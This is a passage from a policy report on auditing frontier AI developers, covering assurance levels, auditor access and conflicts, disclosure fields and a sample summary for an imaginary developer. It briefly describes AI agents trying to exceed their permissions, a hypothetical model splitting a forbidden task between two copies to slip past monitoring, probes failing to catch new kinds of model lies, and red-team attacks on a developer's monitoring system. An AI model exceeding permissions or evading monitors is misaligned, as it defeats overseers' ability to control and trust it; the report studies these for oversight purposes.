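| Methods, time and compute | Four people for nine weeks; they reran 12 of 60 safety tests and made 40,000 automated attacks on the safeguards | "Extensive testing with state-of-the-art methods" |
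| Assurance level | Moderate for models A and B, limited for model C | "Independent assurance" |
| Fees and conflicts | $1.2 million for the audit and $300,000 for other work, together 25% of the auditor's revenue; one team member owns shares in the developer | "The auditor is independent" |
| Opinion | The developer followed its framework except for one late test; the framework is too weak on the theft of model weights | "The audit confirmed our commitment to safety" |

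Every evasive entry could be true.

### Period, models and criteria

If the summary omits the audit's dates and the models examined, readers may assume that the result covers everything the developer runs today. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means examining one part of a company and drawing a wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor might find the public chatbot well protected while staff use an unexamined research model with much wider permissions. A model can also become more dangerous if the developer gives it a new tool or loosens a filter, so the summary has to identify each model's safeguards too.

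Even a precise entry goes out of date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, about three would appear between annual audits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions on which each conclusion depends, and to withdraw or downgrade the conclusion when those conditions change. For example, an auditor could write that the conclusion lapses if the developer lets the model browse the internet unsupervised.

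The criteria entry has to give the version of the framework and explain how the auditor made its promises testable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) includes the example of a promise to seek internal and external feedback on a report about a model's capabilities. Without a more specific test, a developer could keep that promise with one phone call.

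Homewood and colleagues suggest translating such promises into specific controls. Suppose a developer promises to keep its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. The auditor could check whether two staff members are assigned to monitor it and whether the company reviews possible threats every quarter. Under this proposal, the developer or a firm it hires would write the controls before the audit, so the developer could end up with controls that are easy to meet. Readers therefore need to know who wrote the controls and which promises the auditor found too vague to test.

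### Access given and refused

Homewood and colleagues sort an auditor's evidence into four tiers. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts, describes how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence includes internal reports and process documents. Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff and watching them work. Technical evidence comes from the models, logs and monitoring systems. An auditor who sees only structural evidence can confirm that a safety committee exists, but not whether anyone listens to it.

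Two recent investigations show how much the details of an audit matter. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that both used embedded evaluators, outsiders who worked inside the developer. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The pilot showed that a short visit can uncover real problems, but it covered too little to establish that the monitoring works.

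The second investigation followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days to answer seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved. Charnock and colleagues add that the researchers had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could truthfully have written that independent experts investigated on site without telling readers about any of these limits.

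Developers sometimes have good reasons to refuse access, including security. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused through third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators should get whatever they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. The summary should include that reason in general terms and the conclusions the refusal affects. A list of what the auditor received is not enough, because readers cannot tell what is missing from it.

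Brundage and colleagues go further, and want auditors to draw an adverse inference, counting a refusal of access as evidence against the developer unless it has an adequate justification. They cite the PCAOB's rules as a precedent, but those rules ordinarily lead an auditor to give no opinion rather than a negative one. Withholding the opinion is easier to defend, since the auditor does not have to guess what the missing logs contain.

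### Methods, time and compute

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments may help confirm a developer's safety claims, add independent methods or supply extra expertise. Rerunning the developer's own tests shows whether it reported them honestly, but repeats any flaw in their design. The summary therefore has to say which tests the auditor repeated and which it designed.

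Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from more resources. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied each probe's access to the model, the amount of data it had, and its size, which was their measure of computing power. The deepest access included the model's hidden layers, the intermediate steps between a question and its answer.

The researchers tried this on three tasks. In the first, they used the probe to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. In the second, they used it to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different one. In the third, they used it to detect lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. They scored the second and third tasks by the chance that a probe would rank a random dishonest response as more suspicious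 than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Deeper access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a gap between two groups | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, for probes of moderate size or larger | Cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Catch a substituted answer | Raised the average score from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped, except for the smallest probes |
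| Detect a language model's lies | First hidden layer added 0.13; each later one added 0.01 or less | Added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Added at most 0.035 with the most data |

More data could not always make up for missing access. In the second task, a probe given only the model's final answer did no better than guessing, however much data it had. In the third, probes with 3,000 conversations but no access to the model's hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 they scored with only 100 conversations and access to one hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations and one layer, they scored 0.98.

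But these scores applied only to the kind of lie the researchers had trained the probe on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, in which a model under pressure chooses a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. An auditor who reported only the 0.99 would give readers far too much confidence that the model is honest.

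These numbers cannot serve as minimum requirements for a frontier audit, because the first two tasks used tiny models trained on artificial data and none of the tasks involved documents or staff. The numbers do show that no single amount of access or data suits every claim. The auditor should therefore report resources separately for each main conclusion, and state whether it tested its methods on the kind of behaviour it was looking for.

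### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies. Each level includes the access granted at lower levels. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents; managers' statements | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
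| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computer use; safety cases; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All model internals and training data; relevant internal messages; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
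| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout the infrastructure; hardware checks; inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ most in how far the auditor trusts the developer. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the developer's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the developer is not actively deceiving it and that the areas it sampled are typical. An AAL-3 conclusion is highly likely to be true, but someone who expects the developer to cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is for cases where no party trusts any other, such as checking whether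 the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

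Stating the level prevents readers from treating a lack of bad findings as proof of safety. After three weeks of queries, an auditor may honestly report no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but a more skilled attacker might still get that help.

A single label can mislead when an audit meets the conditions of a higher level in some respects but only those of a lower level in others. METR's pilot at Anthropic had much deeper access than AAL-1 requires, but lasted only three weeks and covered one part of one system. A developer might mention only the access when advertising such a pilot. To prevent this, the auditor could give each conclusion the highest level whose conditions on access, time and methods the auditor had fully met.

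### Fees, other clients and conflicts

Illinois requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest and bans fees that depend on the result. But an auditor may go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again. The summary should therefore state the fee, its share of the auditor's revenue, and any other work the auditor does for the developer. Homewood and colleagues warn that a reviewer who also sells the company consulting or model tests has more to lose from a bad report.

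In other fields, regulators often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An AAL-2 audit costing $1 million would exceed 15% of annual revenue for any firm that earns less than about $6.7 million. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may be impractical because there are so few frontier developers, and that AI may need a higher one. Until a limit is set, publishing the share of the audit firm's revenue that comes from the developer would let readers judge the firm's independence.

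Equity is harder to avoid, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer and own its shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding such shares, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. Evaluators also depend on developers for access, which can matter as much as money to an organisation that studies frontier models. Readers should be able to see whether the auditor has a separate research arrangement with the developer and could lose it.

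The entry should also name every organisation involved and what it did. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms high on compliance work and low on AI expertise, and evaluation organisations such as METR high on AI expertise and low on compliance work. They suggest combining the two. If the summary then named only the accounting firm, readers might trust the technical tests because of that firm's reputation, even if a small subcontractor had carried them out.

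### Did the developer keep its promises, and were they good enough?

A *conformity opinion* states whether the developer followed its own framework. An *adequacy opinion* states whether the framework, as the developer applies it, controls the risk well enough. Readers can easily mistake a conformity opinion for an adequacy opinion, since "the auditor found full compliance" sounds like "the auditor found it safe".

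Suppose a developer commits in its framework only to "assess biological risks before release and take appropriate measures". Its staff test a new model for an afternoon and find that it gives real help to someone building a weapon. They discuss the result, add a warning message and release the model. They have done what the framework required, so the auditor gives a clean conformity opinion.

A second developer promises that outside biologists will test its model for ten days, and that it won't release the model if they find it gives meaningful help. The biologists find none but stop after nine days, and the company releases the model. Its auditor has to report a broken promise. A reader who compared only the two conformity opinions would choose the more dangerous model, and the second developer would learn to promise less next time.

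The usual objection to adequacy opinions is that frontier AI still lacks agreed audit criteria, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Two competent auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same framework, and a developer could hire the more lenient one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that an international network has completed its first guidance on best practice for outside evaluators. This should make tests easier to compare, but auditors who agree on how to measure a risk could still disagree about how much of it to accept.

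The objection is a good reason for caution, but not for leaving adequacy out. Conformity opinions also depend on judgement, because somebody has to decide what "appropriate measures" means. An auditor can notice that a framework sets no limit on biological risk, or relies on an untested safeguard, without having a complete theory of acceptable risk. Until better criteria exist, auditors could restrict their adequacy opinions to specific weaknesses like these and publish the standard they used for each.

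The summary should present the two conclusions side by side, each with its own criteria and assurance level. An auditor might have moderate assurance that staff followed the framework but only limited assurance that the framework is strict enough. If nobody commissioned an adequacy opinion, the auditor should write: "We did not assess whether this framework is strict enough to prevent catastrophic harm." Otherwise, readers would be most likely to misread a clean conformity opinion as a finding that the framework is adequate. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would have to judge adequacy in any case, at least for the largest developers.

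### Pass or fail, grades or a narrative

The auditor also has to choose how to express each conclusion. A pass or fail is easy to understand and hard to disguise, but it gives a late document and a missing weapons test the same result. It also pressures the auditor to pass a nearly compliant developer, because a fail looks so severe.

Grades preserve more information. Homewood and colleagues describe a simple scale of compliant, partially compliant and noncompliant, and a five-level scale that measures how mature a company's processes are. On the second scale, a developer that promised to forecast dangerous capabilities would be at level one if it barely made forecasts, and at level three, the usual target, if it made them consistently and managers fully used them in their decisions. However, a company can run a mature process and still accept too much risk. Averaging the grades would add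 to this problem, since good record-keeping could offset poor security.

A narrative can explain why a failure matters and what remains uncertain, which a grade cannot do. But narratives are hard to compare, and a developer can quote the most favorable sentence from a long one.

In the best summary, the auditor would state the conformity and adequacy conclusions in fixed wording, as accountants do, and grade each major commitment to show where the problems are. A short narrative would explain only the exceptions.

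### What internal audit can add

Many large companies also have an internal audit team, which checks how well the company manages risk and reports directly to the board instead of to senior managers. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) describes this team as the third of three lines of control. The people who build and sell the product are mainly responsible for managing its risks, specialists in areas such as compliance advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether the whole arrangement works.

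An internal team can work all year and see material that the developer would hesitate to show outsiders. Gomez and colleagues point out that confidence in tests of a model fades quickly as attackers find new techniques, while governance changes slowly. Internal auditors could therefore recheck safeguards often and committees less often. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence of any outside assurance of company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks, so there is a gap to fill. Schuett adds that employees could take their concerns to the internal team.

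He also warns that senior managers can capture the team, and that the team's value depends on whether its members can recognise bad practice. The studies he cites associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but they come from other industries. Well-run companies may also be more likely to invest in internal audit, which could explain the association.

Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too close to the company to provide credible assurance on its own. Its reports also go to the board, so if the directors read a critical report and approved the launch anyway, customers and the public might never find out. Outsourcing internal audit does not solve this, and if the developer hired the same firm that issues the public audit opinion, that firm could be checking its own work.

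An outside auditor can save time by using the internal team's results if it repeats a sample of the tests and reports how many it repeated. If the internal team ran all 60 safety tests and the outside auditor repeated none of them, the auditor's published opinion would depend on the developer's own claims.

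## What the summary should say about the developer

Once readers know how far to trust the audit, they need its findings about the developer in a form they can compare with last year's summary and with other companies' summaries. The table lists eight fields. Developers currently choose how to measure most of these, so two figures with the same label may describe different things.

| Field | Measure | Unit | What prevents comparison |
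|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Score on a named test, beside a threshold and a human score | Percentage correct, with a margin of error | Different versions of the test; different effort to draw out the model's ability |
| Safeguards | Harmful requests that get through; expert effort needed to get past | Percentage of attempts; hours | Attackers' skill and persistence; what counts as a harmful answer |
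| Model weights | People able to copy them; result of an outside team's attempt to steal them | Number of people; days | Company size; what counts as access |
| Internal use | Changes to training systems that a human expert reviewed; time that models work unsupervised | Percentage; hours | What counts as a change or a review |
| Incidents | Incidents by severity; delay before reporting | Number per 100,000 hours of use; days | Developers that monitor more find more |
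| Deployment decisions | Who approved, when, and who objected | Role and date; days between the last results and approval | Committees with the same name have different powers |
| Open findings | Unfixed problems, each with an owner, deadline and status | Number by severity; days overdue | Some developers set easier deadlines or merge several problems into one |
| Changes since the last report | Commitments added, strengthened, weakened or removed | Number of commitments | One developer's single commitment may be another's three |

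### Dangerous capabilities

A test score means little without the conditions of the test. OpenAI gave its o3 model, released in April 2025, a virology test in which it had to choose one correct answer to each question. It scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. The test's designers later asked both models to choose every correct answer, which is harder, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling, hiding a real improvement.

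Readers also need human scores for comparison. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added results from human experts and found that the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

The standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) deals with these problems for tests of chemical and biological knowledge by setting out 28 criteria for reporting such tests. The criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how it was built and graded, the methods used to draw out the model's ability, the model's score, the baseline for comparison, and how the results are interpreted. Assessors give one point for each criterion a developer satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

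In one sample text, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model cannot give expert help with laboratory problems. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it can, and would call for more testing. Registering the threshold stops the developer from choosing a more convenient one after seeing the score.

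Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to three reports that developers had published before the standard existed. At least one developer partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria in their comparison, and none satisfied the other seven. None gave an example question or full details of how testers had drawn out the model's ability, and none said what result would prove its conclusion wrong. Reporting also varied within OpenAI, which at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3 but only 8 of 22 for another.

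STREAM grades how well a developer describes a test, so a developer could get full marks for describing a bad test well. McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody should use it to judge whether a model is safe. STREAM is also too long for a one-page summary. In the summary, the auditor could publish the exact model version, whether safeguards were on, the score with its margin of error, the human baseline, the threshold, and when the developer set that threshold. The rest could go in the full audit report.

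### Safeguards and model weights

A developer that tests a model only with its safeguards on can make it look less dangerous than it would be in the hands of someone who got past them. The summary therefore needs one score for the model without safeguards and a separate measure of how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

The share of harmful requests that get through is easy to calculate and easy to misread. Suppose that 1% do, and that each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 300 times has this chance of succeeding at least once:

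1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The percentage suits a developer worried about casual misuse. The number of hours a skilled team needed to find a reliable way past the safeguards is more informative about determined attackers. But one team may do in ten hours what takes another a hundred, so a developer that hires a weaker team will get a better figure. An auditor could remove much of this difference by using the same team on several developers.

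Developers have published very little about the security of their model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores 16 companies on promises made in 2023. They averaged 52% overall but 17% on weight security, where 11 of them scored zero. The scores reflect only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero. An auditor could distinguish such a company from one with poor security and report the result without describing the defences.

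The number of people who can copy the weights is a useful start, but companies may count differently. One might include only staff with permission to download the files, while another also includes engineers who could give themselves permission. The result of an outside team's attempt to steal the weights is harder to manipulate if the summary gives the team's starting point. A team that starts with an employee's laptop has an easier job than one that starts on the public internet.

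### Models that only staff use

Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Two proposals from that year on reporting about internal models differ on which models to include.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers internal systems that pose more risk than anything the developer has released. A system might qualify because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or learned in a way that makes its goals harder to check. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the developer's core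 systems, even if the public can also use the model.

The summary should list a public model that the developer uses, with the usual safeguards, to write training code for its next model. It should also list a more capable unreleased model, even if staff use it only to draft advertisements. Charnock and colleagues would include only the first. The IAPS guide would include the second but probably not the first. Both belong in the summary because an error in training code can pass into the next model whether or not the current one is public, and the unreleased model could be a target for theft regardless of how staff used it.

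The proposals also ask for different kinds of information. Charnock and colleagues offer a list of questions and mark four as priorities:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it would respond to them
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards apply to internal models
- what proportion of changes to the training systems a human expert reviews, and how

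Delaney and colleagues want the developer to make a safety case based on means, motive and opportunity. The developer has to consider whether a model could cause serious harm, whether it is inclined to, and whether it would get the chance to do so undetected. The developer then has to ask the same questions about employees who might misuse or steal the model. They expect the argument that a model lacks the means to cause serious harm will become weaker as models improve.

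Answers to fixed questions are easier to compare than safety cases, but a safety case explains why an answer matters. If experts review only 70% of the changes a model makes, the risk depends heavily on whether the rest affect the training of the next model or the colours of an internal website. The summary could give the percentage and one sentence from the auditor about the unreviewed changes.

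Some of the proposed numbers need tighter definitions. Charnock and colleagues would let developers report internal models' share of the computing used to run models within the company in operations, GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) or tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Suppose these models handle 20% of the tokens but need five times as many GPU-hours per token as the other models. Their share of GPU-hours would be:

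(20 × 5) ÷ (20 × 5 + 80) ≈ 56%

A developer could choose the 20% to look cautious or the 56% to impress investors. A standard would have to pick one unit.

Delaney and colleagues ask developers to show that internal use adds little risk beyond that of publicly available AI. If a rival released a more dangerous model, this baseline would shift and the same internal model would become easier to justify. Charnock and colleagues worry that developers will use governance disclosures in a similar way, by pointing to competitors with weaker rules. Publishing the measurements along with any comparison would at least let readers see whether a developer's own risk had risen.

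Annual summaries are too infrequent for this field. Charnock and colleagues want a report after every significant change in internal use, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Delaney and colleagues also suggest quarterly reports, with an update within 14 days if new facts undermine the safety case. The annual summary could list the quarterly reports, say whether the developer filed each on time, and record any model that staff began and stopped using between audits.

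Charnock and colleagues include the approximate number and seniority of people with access to internal models in their list, though they would share sensitive details only with trusted outsiders. The IAPS guide would instead put information about insider threats, including access counts, in a confidential annex for regulators. The total number of people with access seems safe enough to publish, but describing which teams have access and how the company monitors them could help a thief.

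Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify any of this from a developer's report alone. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training data and advises legislators not to require disclosures that nobody can verify without also creating a way to check them. Auditors with inside access could do this checking. METR has already worked this way at four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), whose strongest internal models it was able to examine for a report it published in May 2026.

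### Incidents and deployment decisions

If the summary gives only a count of incidents, developers can look better by monitoring less. Suppose one company monitors all its internal AI agents and finds 40 attempts to exceed their permissions. Another monitors a random tenth of its agents and finds six. If the sample is typical, the second company had about 60 attempts, but its published figure looks far better. The summary therefore has to give the share of activity that the developer monitored, and preferably an incident rate per 100,000 hours of use.

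Delaney and colleagues want a low threshold for reporting a model's misbehaviour, because minor events can be warning signs. There would be too many minor events to describe in a one-page summary, so it could describe serious incidents individually and give only a rate for the rest. It should also give the time between discovery and report. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while the EU code allows between two and 15 days, depending on severity. A developer could meet these deadlines and still be slow to notice the incident, so the summary should also say when the incident began.

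The field on deployment decisions should name who approved a model's release and who approved its internal use, and describe what the safety staff advised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions and to document its safety advisory group's decisions internally. An auditor could compare the published reasoning with the internal record.

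STREAM has two criteria that would help here, covering how long staff had to interpret the test results before deployment and any notable disagreements over what the results meant. If the last results arrived on Monday and the company launched the model on Tuesday, readers would have good reason to doubt that the results influenced the decision. Comparing companies is still difficult because a safety committee may have the power to stop a launch at one company and only to advise at another, so the summary should state which applies.

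### Open findings and changes since the last report

A public list of open findings would show whether a developer fixes the problems that its auditors find. Each entry needs a short description, the job title of the person responsible, the original deadline and the current status. The original deadline matters most, because without it a developer could keep extending the deadline and never appear late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a line from OpenAI's framework about summarising security findings and repair work for the public, so at least one developer has considered a similar idea.

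The total number of open findings is a poor basis for comparison, because an auditor could record weak passwords in six offices as one finding or six. The number of days the most serious finding is overdue is a better measure, although it still depends on how generous the original deadline was.

The developer's own commitments can also change between audits without readers noticing. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of the revision identified every material change. For every 50 material changes, companies clearly identified about 18, partly identified 17 and left out 15. Zhu calls the share that readers could miss the silent revision rate:

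Strict rate: (15 + 17) ÷ 50 = 64%

Lenient rate: 15 ÷ 50 = 30%

Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. By the strict measure, companies said nothing about 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

The exact percentages are uncertain. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of classification, and no other person classified the changes independently of Zhu. A change that strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another counted as a weakening. Dividing one commitment into three can also raise the rate. The EU and California already require a developer to justify changes to its framework, but neither requires a list of the commitments that changed. The auditor could publish that list and mark whether each commitment became stronger or weaker. This would take little work, and the case for it does not depend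 on the exact percentages.

### Claims that a reader can check

Numbers help only if readers can find out how the developer got them. In *From Claim to Check*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Chaudhury tried to verify 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, using only the information released alongside them. Chaudhury graded the claims with a six-field rubric for whether an outsider has what is needed to repeat the check. Only 21% were directly verifiable. Most failures came from ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, or lack of access to the materials and conditions needed to repeat it.

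The sample is small, but a study with a larger one had a similar result. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, examined 412 claims from model cards and public benchmark reports and found that 38.1% of all the claims, but only 26.3% of the safety claims, were well supported. The two studies used different scales, so the percentages are not directly comparable, and neither shows that the unverifiable claims were false.

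Suppose Tarnbrook, an imaginary developer, writes that its model T3 is "highly resistant to misuse". Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what exactly the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Tarnbrook's sentence answers none of these questions. A version that avoids Chaudhury's three common failures might read:

> On November 1, 2028, we sent T3 each of the 400 requests in version 2 of a public test set once, through our public interface with default settings. T3 refused 388 of them (97%). Our grading program counts anything other than a clear refusal as a failure. We have attached the requests, answers and program, and this version of T3 will stay available for a year. We will withdraw the claim if a repeat of the test produces fewer than 380 refusals.

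The wording is now specific, and an outsider has the model, the requests and the grading method needed to repeat the test. The claim is also much narrower. T3 may refuse these 400 requests and still help someone who phrases a request differently, but readers can now see that limit.

Tarnbrook could not publish a test of real questions about biological weapons. Under STREAM, an independent body can see the hazardous details and confirm them in a statement that the developer publishes. A claim based on the test would still not be directly verifiable by Chaudhury's standard, because the public could not repeat the test. The summary should distinguish claims that anyone can check from those that only the auditor has checked.

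### A sample summary

The eight fields might look like this for Tarnbrook. T3 is its public model, and T4 is a newer model that only staff use. The auditor's methods, fees and conflicts of interest would appear alongside them.

| Field | Tarnbrook, year to December 31, 2028 |
|---|---|
| Opinion | Moderate assurance for T3, limited for T4. Tarnbrook's safety claims are accurate in all material respects, except its claim that T3 refuses at least 97% of requests for help with biological weapons. This is true only in English. |
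| Dangerous capabilities | 200 virology questions, safeguards off. T3 scored 51% (margin of error 44% to 58%) and T4 scored 58% (51% to 65%). Science undergraduates scored 60%. Tarnbrook chose 60% as its threshold before testing. |
| Safeguards | T3 refused 1,568 of 1,600 requests for help with biological weapons in English (98%) and 340 of 400 in five other languages (85%). |
| Model weights | 46 people can copy them, down from 61. An outside team given an ordinary employee's account failed to do so in 15 days. |
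| Internal use | Staff have used T4 since October 12 to write code and training data. Experts reviewed 1,420 of its 2,000 changes to training systems (71%). Its longest unsupervised run was nine hours. |
| Incidents | No critical safety incidents. T4 tried to exceed its permissions 11 times in 220,000 hours of use (5 per 100,000). Tarnbrook monitored all of this use. |
| Deployment decisions | The chief executive approved T3 on March 4, six days after the last test results. Two of the seven members of the safety committee, which can only advise, objected that staff had done too little testing in other languages. The head of research approved T4 for internal use on October 10. |
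| Open findings | 1. Improve safeguards in other languages. Owner: head of safeguards. Due March 31, 2029. In progress. |
| | 2. Give a hardware security key to everyone who can copy the weights. Owner: head of security. Due September 30, 2028. **92 days overdue**; 14 of 46 people still have none. |
| Changes | Version 3 of the framework replaced version 2 on July 1. Strengthened: outside testers now examine every public model. Weakened: staff test internal models every six months instead of every three. |

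A regulator would probably worry most about T4. Its score is below the threshold, but the margin of error extends above it, so the test does not rule out a dangerous level of skill. Tarnbrook weakened its testing schedule three months before staff began using T4. If it last tested T4 in October, the old framework would have required another test in January, but the new one allows it to wait until April. Also, 14 people who can copy the weights have no hardware key. Together, these facts give the regulator good reason to ask for an immediate retest and a firm date for issuing the missing keys, though none of them would be an emergency on its own.

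The regulator would also notice that two committee members had predicted the problem with other languages before T3's release. It could ask why the chief executive overruled them and whether the committee should have the power to delay a launch.

For a customer, T3 matters more. A company that wants an English-speaking assistant can be somewhat reassured by the 98%. One that plans to offer it in Portuguese should ask whether Portuguese was among the five languages, and might add its own filter or wait for the correction due in March. An average would have been less useful to both companies. T3 refused 95.4% of all 2,000 requests, but if 93% of the requests had been in English, the average would have risen above 97% and hidden the weakness.

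The customer still could not tell whether T3 was safer than a rival's model. If another developer reported that its model refused 99% of harmful requests, that developer might have better safeguards or might have tested them with easier requests. Readers can fairly compare Tarnbrook's results from one year to the next if the auditor repeats the same test, but they can fairly compare companies only if the companies' models are given the same test.

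### Is it too early to standardise?

TechNet, which represents technology companies, and the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argue that the standards or methods needed for this kind of audit do not yet exist. The history of accounting gives their view some support. After the stock market crash of 1929, the American Institute of Accountants proposed "generally accepted accounting principles" by choosing among practices that businesses had developed over centuries. Tim O'Reilly, who describes this history in *One Year Later* (2025), thought it too early to set equivalent standards for AI and wanted developers to share their best practices first. According to the essay's foreword, the AI Disclosures Project, which he co-directs, did not get very far with a standard language for such a new technology.

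But Congress required companies to publish financial information in 1933 and 1934, before accountants had finished working out the rules, and left the details to the profession. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which now writes the rules, was not founded until 1973. In the forty years between, investors read accounts prepared under rules that were still changing. An AI law could likewise require the eight fields now and let auditors and researchers improve the measures.

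There is also more existing practice to draw on than the objection implies. Between them, the three reports Reed and colleagues examined at least partly satisfied most of the STREAM criteria. A first standard could require what at least one developer already does. Early accountants built on existing practice in much the same way, although they had centuries of bookkeeping to draw on, and three reports are a thin basis by comparison.

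Fixed measures could do harm if developers began to optimise for them. A company might train a model on questions like those in the official test, or teach it to refuse only the standard harmful requests. Tests also become less informative as models improve. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which measure skill at AI research and programming, but they note that the best models may be approaching the maximum score on both. A law that named either test could require developers to keep publishing a score after it had stopped being useful to readers.

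Several precautions would reduce the problem without removing it. The auditor can keep some test questions secret and replace them every year. When a test stops being useful, developers can report the old and new tests together for one year so that readers can still follow the trend. The standard can specify how to describe a test while leaving the choice of test open, as STREAM does. Leaving the choice open makes figures from different companies less comparable, but the descriptions would at least show readers when a comparison was unfair.

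The case for waiting is much weaker for some fields than for others. It takes no scientific advance to list who approved a model, which commitments changed, how long a correction is overdue, or when the developer reported an incident. Companies already keep many such records for their own use, and O'Reilly's project came to see these internal logs and monitoring systems as a better starting point than a new vocabulary. Legislators could standardise these fields immediately. For capabilities and safeguards, they could standardise the description of each test now, and require common tests and thresholds only after auditors have tried several on more than one developer.

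## Redaction, editorial control and timing of publication

The developer usually has several chances to change, shorten or delay an auditor's finding before the public reads it. Suppose Tarnbrook's auditor finds that T4 can split a forbidden task between two copies of itself, and that the monitoring system then misses half of T4's attempts to exceed its permissions.

| Stage | What could happen to the finding |
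|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | An engineer mentions the flaw in conversation, and the contract bars the auditor from publishing anything learned that way |
| Comments on the draft | Tarnbrook corrects a wrong date, then asks the auditor to change "serious" to "notable" |
| Redaction | Tarnbrook removes the failure rate as a trade secret |
| Time for repairs | Tarnbrook asks for 90 days to fix the flaw before anyone reads about it |
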